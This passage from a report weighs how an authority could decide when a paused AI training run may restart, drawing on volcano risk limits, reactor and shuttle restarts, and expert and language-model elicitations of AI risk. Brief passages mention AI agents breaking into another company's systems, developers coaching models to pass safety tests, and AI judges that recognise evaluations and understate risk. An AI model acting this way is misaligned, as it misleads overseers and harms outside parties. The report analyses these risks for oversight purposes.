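| Wording of the target questions | Redefining "escape" to leave out an awkward case |
| Panel rules: who qualifies, how many must answer, when discussion ends | Choosing or dropping experts for their views |
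| Combination method | Picking the weights that permit a restart |
| Risk limit | Raising the acceptable risk to match the estimate |
| Response to a split result | Treating disagreement as permission |

The last row is the easiest to forget. Suppose the risk limit is 5 percent, seven of ten experts put the risk at 2 percent, and three put it at 25 percent. The median is 2 percent, which is below the limit, but the mean is 8.9 percent, which is above it. An authority that had set only the limit could defend either ending the pause or continuing it. It could have specified beforehand that it would use the mean, or that if the experts were this divided, it would allow only small training runs until the panel had examined why they disagreed.

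Organizers who find a mistake in the rules after setting them can still correct it if they publish the change with its date and reasons, and report the conclusion they would have reached under the original rule.

### Whakaari: fixed limits and fresh estimates

In November 2012, four scientists were at the Te Maari vent in New Zealand a few minutes before it erupted without useful warning. Three of them worked for GNS Science, the institute that monitors the country's volcanoes. An investigation recommended a numerical rule for fieldwork. *Evaluating life-safety risk for fieldwork on active volcanoes*, by Deligne, Jolly and colleagues, describes the resulting rule, which the institute has used at the island volcano Whakaari (White Island).

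| Estimated risk of death per hour | What a staff member needs |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Normal safety procedures and their own consent |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Approval from the head of volcanology as well |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Approval from the natural hazards director too, in exceptional cases only |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | No access |

The limits are based on a common workplace standard, a risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Active field staff spend about ten hours a year in the most dangerous places. At an hourly risk of 1 in 100,000, ten hours add up to 1 in 10,000, so anyone who works at a higher hourly risk may use up a year's allowance on one trip. Managers agreed the top limit with the institute's board.

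The limits stay the same, but the monitoring team makes a new estimate of the danger each time. A moderator emails the team a precisely worded question, such as how likely an eruption is to reach beyond the rim of a named crater within 13 weeks. At least eight people must answer, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist, and only the moderator knows who they are. Each gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The analysts pool these figures, count the best estimates twice, and take the 84th percentile to be cautious. Deligne and colleagues concede that team members differ on what "lowest" and "highest" mean. The estimate expires after 13 weeks when unrest is minor and after one week when the volcano has erupted, and any team member can request a new one sooner.

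After a short eruption in April 2016, the team's figure was 30 percent for the following week. A week has 168 hours, so

hourly chance of an eruption = 1 − (1 − 0.30)^(1/168) = 0.0021

The analysts combined this with the chance that flying rocks or hot flows would kill someone at various distances. At a viewpoint 100 meters from the vent, the risk of death was about 1 in 3,100 per hour. It fell to 1 in 10,000 at 520 meters and to 1 in 100,000 at 1,060 meters.

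The published figures are also inconsistent. The method assumes that any eruption kills anyone at the vent, so the risk there was 2.1 in 1,000, above the limit for access. But the analysts drew their map from a line fitted through four sites, and that line gives only 0.87 in 1,000 at the vent. The map therefore showed no completely closed area. An organizer can fix a limit without specifying which number to compare with it.

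### The 2019 disaster

On December 2, 2019, the team put the chance of an eruption over the next four weeks at 8 to 14 percent. GNS Science staff made their last trip on December 4, according to the organization's *Whakaari Update*. Five days later the volcano erupted and killed 22 tourists and guides.

The limits might still have let scientists visit. With the upper estimate of 14 percent and the hazard assumptions of 2016, the risk at the 100-meter viewpoint would have been about 3 in 100,000 an hour, low enough for a visit with the head of volcanology's approval. The method kept staff exposure small on average but could not predict the day of an eruption.

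GNS Science used the results only for its own staff, not to govern the tours, so at times the public could walk where its staff could not. When that happened, the institute announced that its staff were staying away. Visitors could also see the official alert level, but *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) explains that the level describes current activity and is not directly linked to risk. The lower level reported in SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) therefore does not establish that visits are acceptably safe.

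A limit on each person's risk would also have been the wrong test for tours. If groups had been on the island for four hours a day throughout those four weeks, each visitor would have faced a small risk, but the chance of an eruption while some group was there would have been between 1.4 and 2.5 percent. A volcanologist gave evidence that the tour groups were a "societal risk" for this reason (Xia 2023, *Whakaari White Island eruption trial*). The institute's method does not estimate the chance of many deaths at once.

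Even the pilots who flew the scientists in and waited on the island did not reliably get the information. According to the judge's sentencing notes in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (Thomas, 2024), GNS Science had no formal process for giving pilots its risk assessments or exclusion zones, which contained far more information than its public bulletins. Scientists and pilots often talked before a trip, but nobody recorded what they said. The judge fined the institute NZ$54,000. GNS Science points out that this charge was unrelated to the disaster.

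The company that owned the island had no such assessment either. The High Court quashed the company's conviction because the company did not control the tours and had reasonably relied on the agencies that monitored the volcano, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025). But Akoorie reports the judge's remark that an assessment from GNS Science would have shown the owners that the risk was rising. The people who most needed the institute's careful estimate and fixed limit did not have them. A criterion for AI training should therefore specify whom it protects. A company could set a strict limit on damage to its own network and still leave out other companies, like the one an AI developer's agents broke into in July 2026.

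### Campi Flegrei: judgment before the crisis

Hundreds of thousands of people live in Campi Flegrei, a volcanic basin west of Naples. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at the port of Pozzuoli rose by about 1.8 meters, and the authorities evacuated some 40,000 people, but the volcano did not erupt. *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* (Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to get most of the expert judgment done before the next crisis.

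Over several rounds, volcanologists chose which signals would count, such as earthquakes and ground uplift, and set two thresholds for each. A reading below the lower threshold counts as normal and one above the upper threshold as fully anomalous. If the thresholds for uplift were 2 and 6 centimeters in three months (invented figures), an uplift of 4 centimeters, halfway between them, would count as half an anomaly. A computer model then uses an event tree to estimate the probability that the volcano is restless, that magma is the cause and that an eruption will follow. The probability is higher when there are more anomalies or when the experts gave them more weight.

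With the Italian model, two analysts with the same readings get the same answer within minutes, and neither can soften it under pressure from a mayor. At Whakaari, the people who estimate the danger work beside colleagues who want to collect samples, and they know which estimate would require a director's signature. But the Whakaari team can respond to a signal that nobody foresaw, while the Italian model uses only the inputs its designers included.

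The model's thresholds can also become outdated. The ground at Campi Flegrei has risen by more than a meter since 2005, so uplift that was once unusual has become ordinary. Selva and colleagues ran the model on the 1980s crisis, but the experts already knew how that crisis had ended when they set the thresholds, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do in a new crisis.

The two designs can work together. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* describes a pilot at Whakaari that builds experts' probabilities into a forecasting model. For AI, thresholds set beforehand would suit stopping a training run, which may have to happen within minutes. Restarting is less urgent, so a panel has time to consider evidence that no threshold covers.

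### Two restarts

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimeter thick still held back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred the owner, FirstEnergy, from restarting the plant without its approval, and appointed an oversight panel from the commission's staff. In August the panel issued a restart checklist that covered physical work such as replacing the lid, why the company had missed the damage for years, and whether its managers would now put safety ahead of production.

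The panel met with FirstEnergy in public and closed the items one at a time. It added new items as inspectors found more faults, including emergency pumps that debris might have disabled. The Commission approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery, and required annual outside assessments of the plant for the next five years.

This is a good model in that the owner did not decide when it had done enough, and items could be added to the list without making it easier to satisfy. But the panel only judged whether each item was adequate, and never had to state how much risk remained when all of them were closed. The list included "safety culture", which the Commission had no agreed way to measure. Experts' probabilities could have shown how confident the panel was on that item. In 2010 inspectors found cracks in the replacement lid too, this time before it had corroded badly.

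The space shuttle program's conditions for resuming flights looked stricter, but its rule for applying them was weaker. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because insulating foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. The accident investigators made 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before the shuttle flew again. In 2005, an outside task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, found that NASA had fully met 12 of them. The three it had not fully met were to stop the tank from shedding debris, to make the shuttle better able to survive a strike, and to be able to repair damage in orbit.

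The task group's job was to report on the recommendations. NASA decided whether to launch, and it launched Discovery that July. A piece of foam weighing about 0.4 kilograms came off the tank and missed the shuttle. NASA then grounded the fleet for another year. The number of conditions met, 12 of 15, was a poor measure of the flight's safety because the other three concerned the danger that had destroyed Columbia.

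Before the next launch, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both put their opposition on record. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, arguing that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, which is weak evidence about the risk he had accepted. Still, anyone can see who disagreed, who decided and why. An authority that keeps the power to override its own criteria should have to leave a record at least as clear.

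### Thresholds for AI

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when an AI model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and so should others working on similar models. The developer then contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for ending a pause might be stricter than the one that triggered it, with harder and more varied tests. This makes sense because a developer that has spent months fixing one failure may have fixed little else. With a single threshold, a model close to it could also pass one day and fail the next by chance. But Alaga and Schuett do not say what the safety threshold should be. They expect each case to need a judgment covering technical, social and organizational factors, with discretion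 for whoever makes it.

Alaga and Schuett set out four options for who decides. Each developer could decide for itself under a voluntary pause, or developers could decide together under a contract, though this may break competition law. The decision could also go to a shared auditor or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, but they acknowledge that companies may hesitate to give one organization so much power over billions of dollars if its verdicts are subjective. A written elicitation protocol would partly address this concern because the companies would agree beforehand on how the people judging them reach a verdict, though they would still be bound by those people's judgment.

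The companies have changed their own thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that its safety framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, and later that month it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Each change may have been reasonable, but each company was revising rules that it had written for itself.

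Anthropic also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

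Counting expectations is sensible, because a threshold that requires the speed-up to appear in the data may be crossed too late. But the finding then depends on whose expectations count and how strong they have to be. Anthropic could have asked named experts for the probability that progress would reach a stated rate by a stated date, and published beforehand the probability that would count as crossing the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the same evidence would have led to the same finding three months earlier. METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and the public version left out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

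### Rules that grow old, and rules that people game

AI changes so fast that a criterion written in January may test for the wrong danger by June. This problem is serious for criteria tied to particular tests and smaller for criteria about outcomes. The criterion "Fewer than 1 percent of runs use the package service to reach the internet" becomes obsolete once the engineers replace the service. "At most a 5 percent chance that an agent reaches any outside computer without permission within 90 days" would still make sense after that change, because experts can account for new routes in their estimates.

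Expiry dates also help. The estimates at Whakaari lapse on a schedule, and an AI authority could make its criteria lapse too, say every six months. It should review them when no restart is pending.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Alaga and Schuett cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer. It can also keep testing slightly different versions of a dangerous model until one passes. If each version has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten will pass. Rivals can abuse a rule too, since a company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause that lets it catch up.

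Organizers can pre-register a test without revealing its questions. They publish its purpose, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed, and deposit the questions with an outside body that releases them after the decision. Experts add protection because they can ask how a model passed and discount a result that looks like coaching. But a developer can try to influence experts too, by offering jobs or access, or by choosing what to show them. An elicitation makes the process harder to game and makes gaming easier to detect afterwards, but a company can still withhold evidence that the panel does not know to request.

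### Who sets the risk limit

Better evidence can improve an estimate of risk, but it can't show how much risk is acceptable. On December 13, 2019, a military team landed on Whakaari to recover bodies when volcanologists put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at about even. GNS Science's risk limits would have barred its own staff from working near the vent. The military and GNS Science had the same estimate but valued the purpose of the trip differently.

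A simple calculation shows where values enter. If waiting costs C and a disaster costs L, and waiting would prevent the disaster, then waiting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above

risk limit = C / L

Suppose, using invented figures, that three more months of pause would cost a company $20 billion (C) and a disaster would cost the world $2 trillion (L). The highest acceptable probability of disaster is then C divided by L, or 1 percent. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own limit is 4 percent, even if its managers are honest and accept the experts' estimate. Setting L also requires moral choices about how much a death counts and whether people not yet born count as much as those alive now. C is disputed too, because it includes the medical advances that a pause delays and the danger that a less careful rival takes the lead.

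Consent also matters, because someone living far from any AI laboratory can't decline the risk of a restart the way a volcanologist can refuse a trip to Whakaari. This is a strong reason not to let developers set the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slower pace while his company led the race.

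Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, argues that laboratories and governments would each prefer a shared slowdown but race because they fear that others will. To hold back, they need proof that their rivals are doing the same, and a witness they all trust. Evaluators with access to the laboratories can supply some of the proof. But if the laboratories hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, the reports won't reassure a competitor, still less a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and states, and their case for it does not depend on distrust of any one company.

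The argument is convincing about who should not choose the limit, but it is less clear that the US and Chinese governments would accept a limit set by an assembly that neither controls. Such an assembly would also need a narrow task. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but that their members usually lack the specialized knowledge to diagnose a technical incident. By that reasoning, an assembly could set a risk limit but would usually lack the knowledge to estimate whether a restart meets it.

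Assemblies are slow, but that would matter little if an assembly set the limit on acceptable risk before any pause began. Its members would need to know what each choice implies, including how long training might stay paused and what would be lost by waiting. If they decided that no risk is acceptable, the pause would never end.

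## What structured elicitations of AI risk have found

A risk limit is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk. Since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate risks from AI, mostly with versions of the Delphi method, and most of them asked how much AI would help people commit crimes or make weapons. None of the studies described here included a question about what would happen if a paused training run restarted, but some had questions in a similar form.

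### From a benchmark score to a financial loss

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a model does well enough on certain tests, the company adds safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that this never measures the risk itself. The goal is to be able to say, for example, that a model with a certain score probably adds more than a certain sum to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. The US aviation regulator already sets a numerical standard, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

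Malcolm Murray and four co-authors had tried part of this idea in March 2025, using the IDEA protocol. They started from Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybersecurity specialists looked at five of the puzzles, ranked by how long people had taken to solve them. For each one, they estimated the chance that an attacker with access to an AI model would succeed in developing malware if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. The organizers gave them 25 percent as the chance without AI.

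*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzle. But one of the two panels gave consistently lower answers than the other. The average gap was 16.6 percentage points, which is large against a starting point of 25 percent. For a puzzle called Unbreakable, the panels averaged 30 and 39 percent. The experts also noted that people had taken longer over Unbreakable than its technical difficulty warranted, so the difficulty ranking was doubtful.

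*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack to turn a probability like this into an estimate of the loss. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds at every step, and the harm if it does.

Suppose that ten gangs each attempt 50 ransomware attacks a year. An attack succeeds if the gang develops working malware (25 percent) and then completes the remaining steps (16 percent), so its chance of success is 4 percent. Victims pay in 30 percent of successful attacks, and the average payment is $550,000. The 30 percent and the $550,000 come from the team's ransomware model, while the 16 percent and the numbers of gangs and attacks are invented.

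expected yearly loss = 10 × 50 × 0.04 × 0.30 × $550,000 = $3.3 million

If criminals get a model that can solve Unbreakable, the loss rises to $4.0 million a year under the lower panel's estimate of 30 percent for the malware step, and to $5.1 million under the higher panel's 39 percent. This nine-point difference on one step raises the extra loss due to AI from $0.7 million a year to $1.8 million. AI could also increase the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the size of the ransom. Experts have to estimate each of these effects, and their errors multiply. Murray and colleagues therefore use distributions instead of single figures. They simulate the whole chain for each expert and pool the results, which preserves the experts' disagreement.

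Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one. Nine specialists answered in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight, and one expert checked them for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable AI models, the ones a pause would concern.

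Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can find the step they disagree with, which is an advantage over a general claim that AI makes cybercrime worse.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, points out that most models of AI risk treat their inputs as unrelated, a weakness that is hard to see in the individual estimates. This is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. As with the cooling pumps that share a power supply, treating the steps as unrelated underestimates the chance that they all succeed. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from ten among five inputs to 45 among ten, so a panel can't estimate them all.

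### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much wider range of risks in less detail. Between September and November 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI that pursues its own goals. Between rounds, they saw the spread of answers and one another's reasons.

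For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
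| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, the average probability was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent). With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 were at 5 percent or more.

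The figure of 18 risks is based on a top severity level that an outcome could reach through either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion and kill nobody would have put that outcome in the top level. Treating that many deaths and that much damage as equally bad in effect values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in each row of the scale may not be equivalent. They originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because yearly damage from some risks already exceeded that. An earlier forecasting tournament instead asked for the probability of at least 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

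The choice of panel probably raised the figures too. Of 826 people invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel nominated themselves or responded to outreach through professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Someone who has spent years on a risk probably thinks it is serious. Saeri and colleagues recognize both problems and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

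The published probabilities are averages, which a few alarmed experts can raise. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the top level. The 10 percent line is also arbitrary. False information averaged 12.8 percent, but its 95 percent interval, from 8.9 to 18.1, includes 10 percent. That interval shows only how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

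The organizers never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and a reader can't calculate it from the 18 figures because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 catastrophes were unrelated and each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one would be 85 percent.

In the elicitation by Saeri and colleagues, the estimated probability of catastrophe from AI that conflicts with human goals, the category closest to what prompted the pauses of 2026, fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent with pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues described those mitigations only briefly to avoid steering the experts, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. The drop therefore can't be credited to any particular safeguard. This is the biggest problem with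 using the estimates to decide whether to end a pause, because the authority making that decision has to know what the risk would be with the safeguards actually in place.

### Forecasts that depend on capabilities and safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did specify the safeguards. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants estimated its probability in 2028, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had gained a certain ability, or that certain protections existed. The medians for the specialists were:

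| Assumption | Yearly probability of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with the safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The specialists estimated that these would remove about nine tenths of the risk that the influenza ability adds.

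A question about resuming training needs this form. The organizers could ask for the probability of a stated harm within a year if training of a named model restarts with a listed set of safeguards, and then ask again with one safeguard missing. If the authority's risk limit were 0.5 percent a year, the risk from the influenza ability, according to the answers in the table, would be within the limit only with the safeguards. The decision would then depend on a law, which no AI company can pass.

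Conditional answers stay useful when the facts change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Anyone using the 0.3 percent figure could switch to the 1.5 percent that the same specialists had given for this situation, without reconvening them.

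The answers can be misleading if read as the effects of safeguards. An expert told to assume a screening law may infer that governments have become more careful in other ways too, and lower her risk estimate for that reason. Elicitors should ask her to hold everything else fixed.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment to estimate the risk of attacks by a lone person, and reaches similar numbers. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Luca Righetti, who wrote the paper, also worked on the forecasting study, so the two estimates are not independent.

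### Scoring a panel against a laboratory trial

As with reactor accidents, a decade without such an epidemic would do little to settle which of these figures is right. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues instead tested forecasters on a related question that would soon have an answer.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

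| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. This hints that knowing a subject and forecasting it are separate skills, but only weakly, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

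Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and picked out the best 15. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. The first median would meet a risk limit of 0.2 percent and the second would not. Although these 15 were good at predicting the trial, they disagreed about the outbreak. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a factor of more than 70.

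When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent and their estimates drew closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the convergence may have been conformity, as Sackman's objection holds. Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial would change people's estimates. If a repeat found that AI raised the novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. An authority could collect such answers before running a safety test.

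Of these studies, this panel is the clearest case of scoring human experts on seed questions, though Parry and colleagues used the scores to select a group rather than to weight their answers. Saeri and colleagues describe no seed questions, and the six steps of Murray and colleagues' method don't include any. Williams and colleagues invited their general forecasters because they had done well in geopolitical tournaments, so those forecasters had been scored, but in another field.

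### Language models as panelists

Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and few people know both AI and the field it threatens. They therefore used language models as both the experts and the facilitator. The organizers prompt five copies of a model to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Another copy, the facilitator, summarizes their answers between rounds.

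Lorenz and Fritz tested the models on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The typical error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 from always guessing the average of the other agents.

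These are good results, but for an easier problem than estimating risk. The panel could see the scores of similar agents, while nobody has a list of past restarts and the harm each one caused. Lorenz and Fritz used only one round in these tests, so the high correlations don't show whether the Delphi discussion helps. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The models had relied mostly on what they knew about particular agents. Using that knowledge is sensible, but they would not have it for a new model that nobody has studied. The ranges that the panelists considered plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

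When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the March 2025 malware study with language models, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 points, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points and were systematically higher. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, both models' estimates of the contribution to sea level by 2050 under the hotter scenario were about half the human median, even though the published results may have been in their training data.

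Five copies of one model are also a poor substitute for five experts. In the ransomware study, copies of the same model given different roles differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing the summary. Different models given the same role differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary. Most of the agreement within a single-model panel therefore comes from its members sharing a model. An organizer could change the result without changing the protocol by trying several models and reporting the one whose result they preferred.

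A trial run with a panel of models can reveal a badly worded question, and would cost far less than finding the fault after a human panel has finished. In the ransomware study, most of the model panelists started from $165,000 when asked about the size of a ransom. They had multiplied the $550,000 payment by the 30 percent chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who pay. Their written reasons revealed the ambiguity, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median.

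Since models differ so much, an organizer might weight them by their scores. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea for this purpose. They set aside a fifth of the questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks as seed questions. Instead of multiplying calibration by information, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the right answer:

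score = average of ln(probability given to the right answer)

weight ∝ e^score

A model that always assigns 80 percent probability to the right answer gets four times the weight of one that always assigns it 20 percent. These weights are much more even than the classical model's.

The weights made little difference with three strong models. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel answered 87.8 percent of the questions on the harder benchmark correctly, compared with 83.8 percent for a plain average. The best single model scored 88.0 percent, so an organizer who knew which one it was could have used it alone.

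The weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics and reliable on other subjects. Accuracy on economics was 67 percent with equal weights and 89 percent with weights set separately for each subject. But the method detected these experts only because some seed questions were about economics. If a model is wrong only about the danger of AI, and no seed question tests that, its good record on other subjects will give its answer about that danger more weight.

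### AI as a judge of AI

That failure is especially worrying when the question is whether AI training can restart. Jackson and colleagues call the problem circular because the models making the estimates have the same kind of design as the models being assessed. As models get better at recognizing when someone is evaluating AI, their answers may become biased in ways that are hard to detect. This can happen even if a model isn't trying to protect itself. If its training left it too confident that sandboxes hold, it will underestimate the risk from its successor, which is dangerous because sandboxes can fail.

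Using a rival company's model avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text and share its blind spots. The evidence on the direction of the error is also mixed. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that language models predicted less total harm than human experts, and the gap grew as the AI under discussion became more capable. The models were also more confident in their answers. But when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than people for some quantities. An authority therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed margin.

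AI can influence a human panel too. Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues showed their experts AI-generated summaries of the group's comments, including comments on the risk that AI will pursue its own goals. The experts could also read the original comments, which limits this influence. But panelists with little time will read only the summary, so the AI that writes it can determine which arguments they notice.

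Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues favor using language models with human oversight rather than excluding them. They also expect policymakers to trust a model's estimate less than a person's, even where the model is more accurate. For a decision to end a pause, this distrust seems justified until someone has scored the models on questions about AI safety.

### What the field considers missing

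Some of the people who built the cyber models also helped write the workshop report, so its criticisms partly concern their own work. The report describes expert elicitation as a way to make up for tests that measure the wrong things. A benchmark shows what a model can do under controlled conditions. Experts have to guess the rest, such as who will misuse the model and how well the victims will defend themselves, though better tests would leave them less to guess.

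The models also need checking against events, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is right without the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. They recommend testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps a novice with the result of a randomized trial. The laboratory trial contradicted most of the forecasters on a question of this kind, which shows how informative such tests can be. Analysts can also vary each input to see where better evidence would help most.

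The most serious concern these studies raise for deciding whether to resume training is incomplete coverage. Analysts can model only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so their totals are often closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A minimum is enough for comparing two safeguards or showing that a risk is too high, but not for showing that a risk is low enough. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent chance of a stated disaster, and the scenarios a panel has examined add up to 3 percent. Training could restart only if somebody estimated that everything the panel left out adds less than 2 percent. Coverage is poorest for loss of control over AI, the danger closest to the one behind the pauses of 2026, because there are no past cases to draw scenarios from.

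## What AI safety experts could be scored on

There are no past cases of lost control over AI to ask about, so seed questions for an AI panel would have to be about things like the result of a test or how often a safeguard failed. AI companies collect such figures all the time, but it is hard to find ones that the panelists don't already know and that bear on the risk of a restart.

### Four kinds of seed question

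All the sample questions below ask for a quantity, because the classical model needs many more questions when the answer is only yes or no.

| Source of the answer | Sample question | Who knows it now | When it arrives |
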